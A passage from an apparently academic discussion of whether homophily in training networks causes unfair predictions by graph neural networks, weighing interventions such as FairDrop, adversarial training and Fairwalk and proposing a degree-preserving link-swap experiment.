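If a change to the training network affects only homophily and the gap narrows, homophily in the data contributed to the gap. Most interventions also change other properties of the network. In the 100-person network, FairDrop with δ = 0.25 would raise the share of cross-group links from 15% to about 35%. It would also reduce the average number of ties from 11.1 to 3.2 in the majority and from 5.75 to 3.3 in the minority, which almost eliminates the difference between the groups. Either change could narrow the gap.

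Methods that directly constrain embeddings or predictions provide even less evidence about what causes a gap. Adversarial training and EAGNN can narrow a gap whether it comes from homophily, unequal records or past discrimination. The success of Zhang and colleagues' method does not establish their claim that homophily is a fundamental reason for unfair predictions. A failed correction does not rule homophily out either, since Fairwalk can fail because many people have no contacts in another group.

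Experiments that increase homophily have a similar weakness. *The Heterophilic Graph Learning Handbook* describes an attack by Luo and colleagues that added only 1% more nodes and made graph neural networks much less fair, including ones designed for fairness. The attack was designed to increase homophily, but it also targeted people for whom the predictions were uncertain, so homophily may not explain all of its effect.

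A cleaner test would swap links while keeping everyone's number of links the same. Researchers could replace one link between two majority members and one between two minority members with two cross-group links among the same four people. About 13 such swaps would reduce assortativity in the 100-person network from 0.26 to almost zero. The researchers could then retrain the model and measure the gap again. Swaps also break up close-knit circles of friends, so the experiment would need a comparison network with the same number of swaps but no change in the share of cross-group links. Even then, the experiment would show only how homophily affects the model's predictions, not whether it caused the differences in jobs, income or repayment already in the data.
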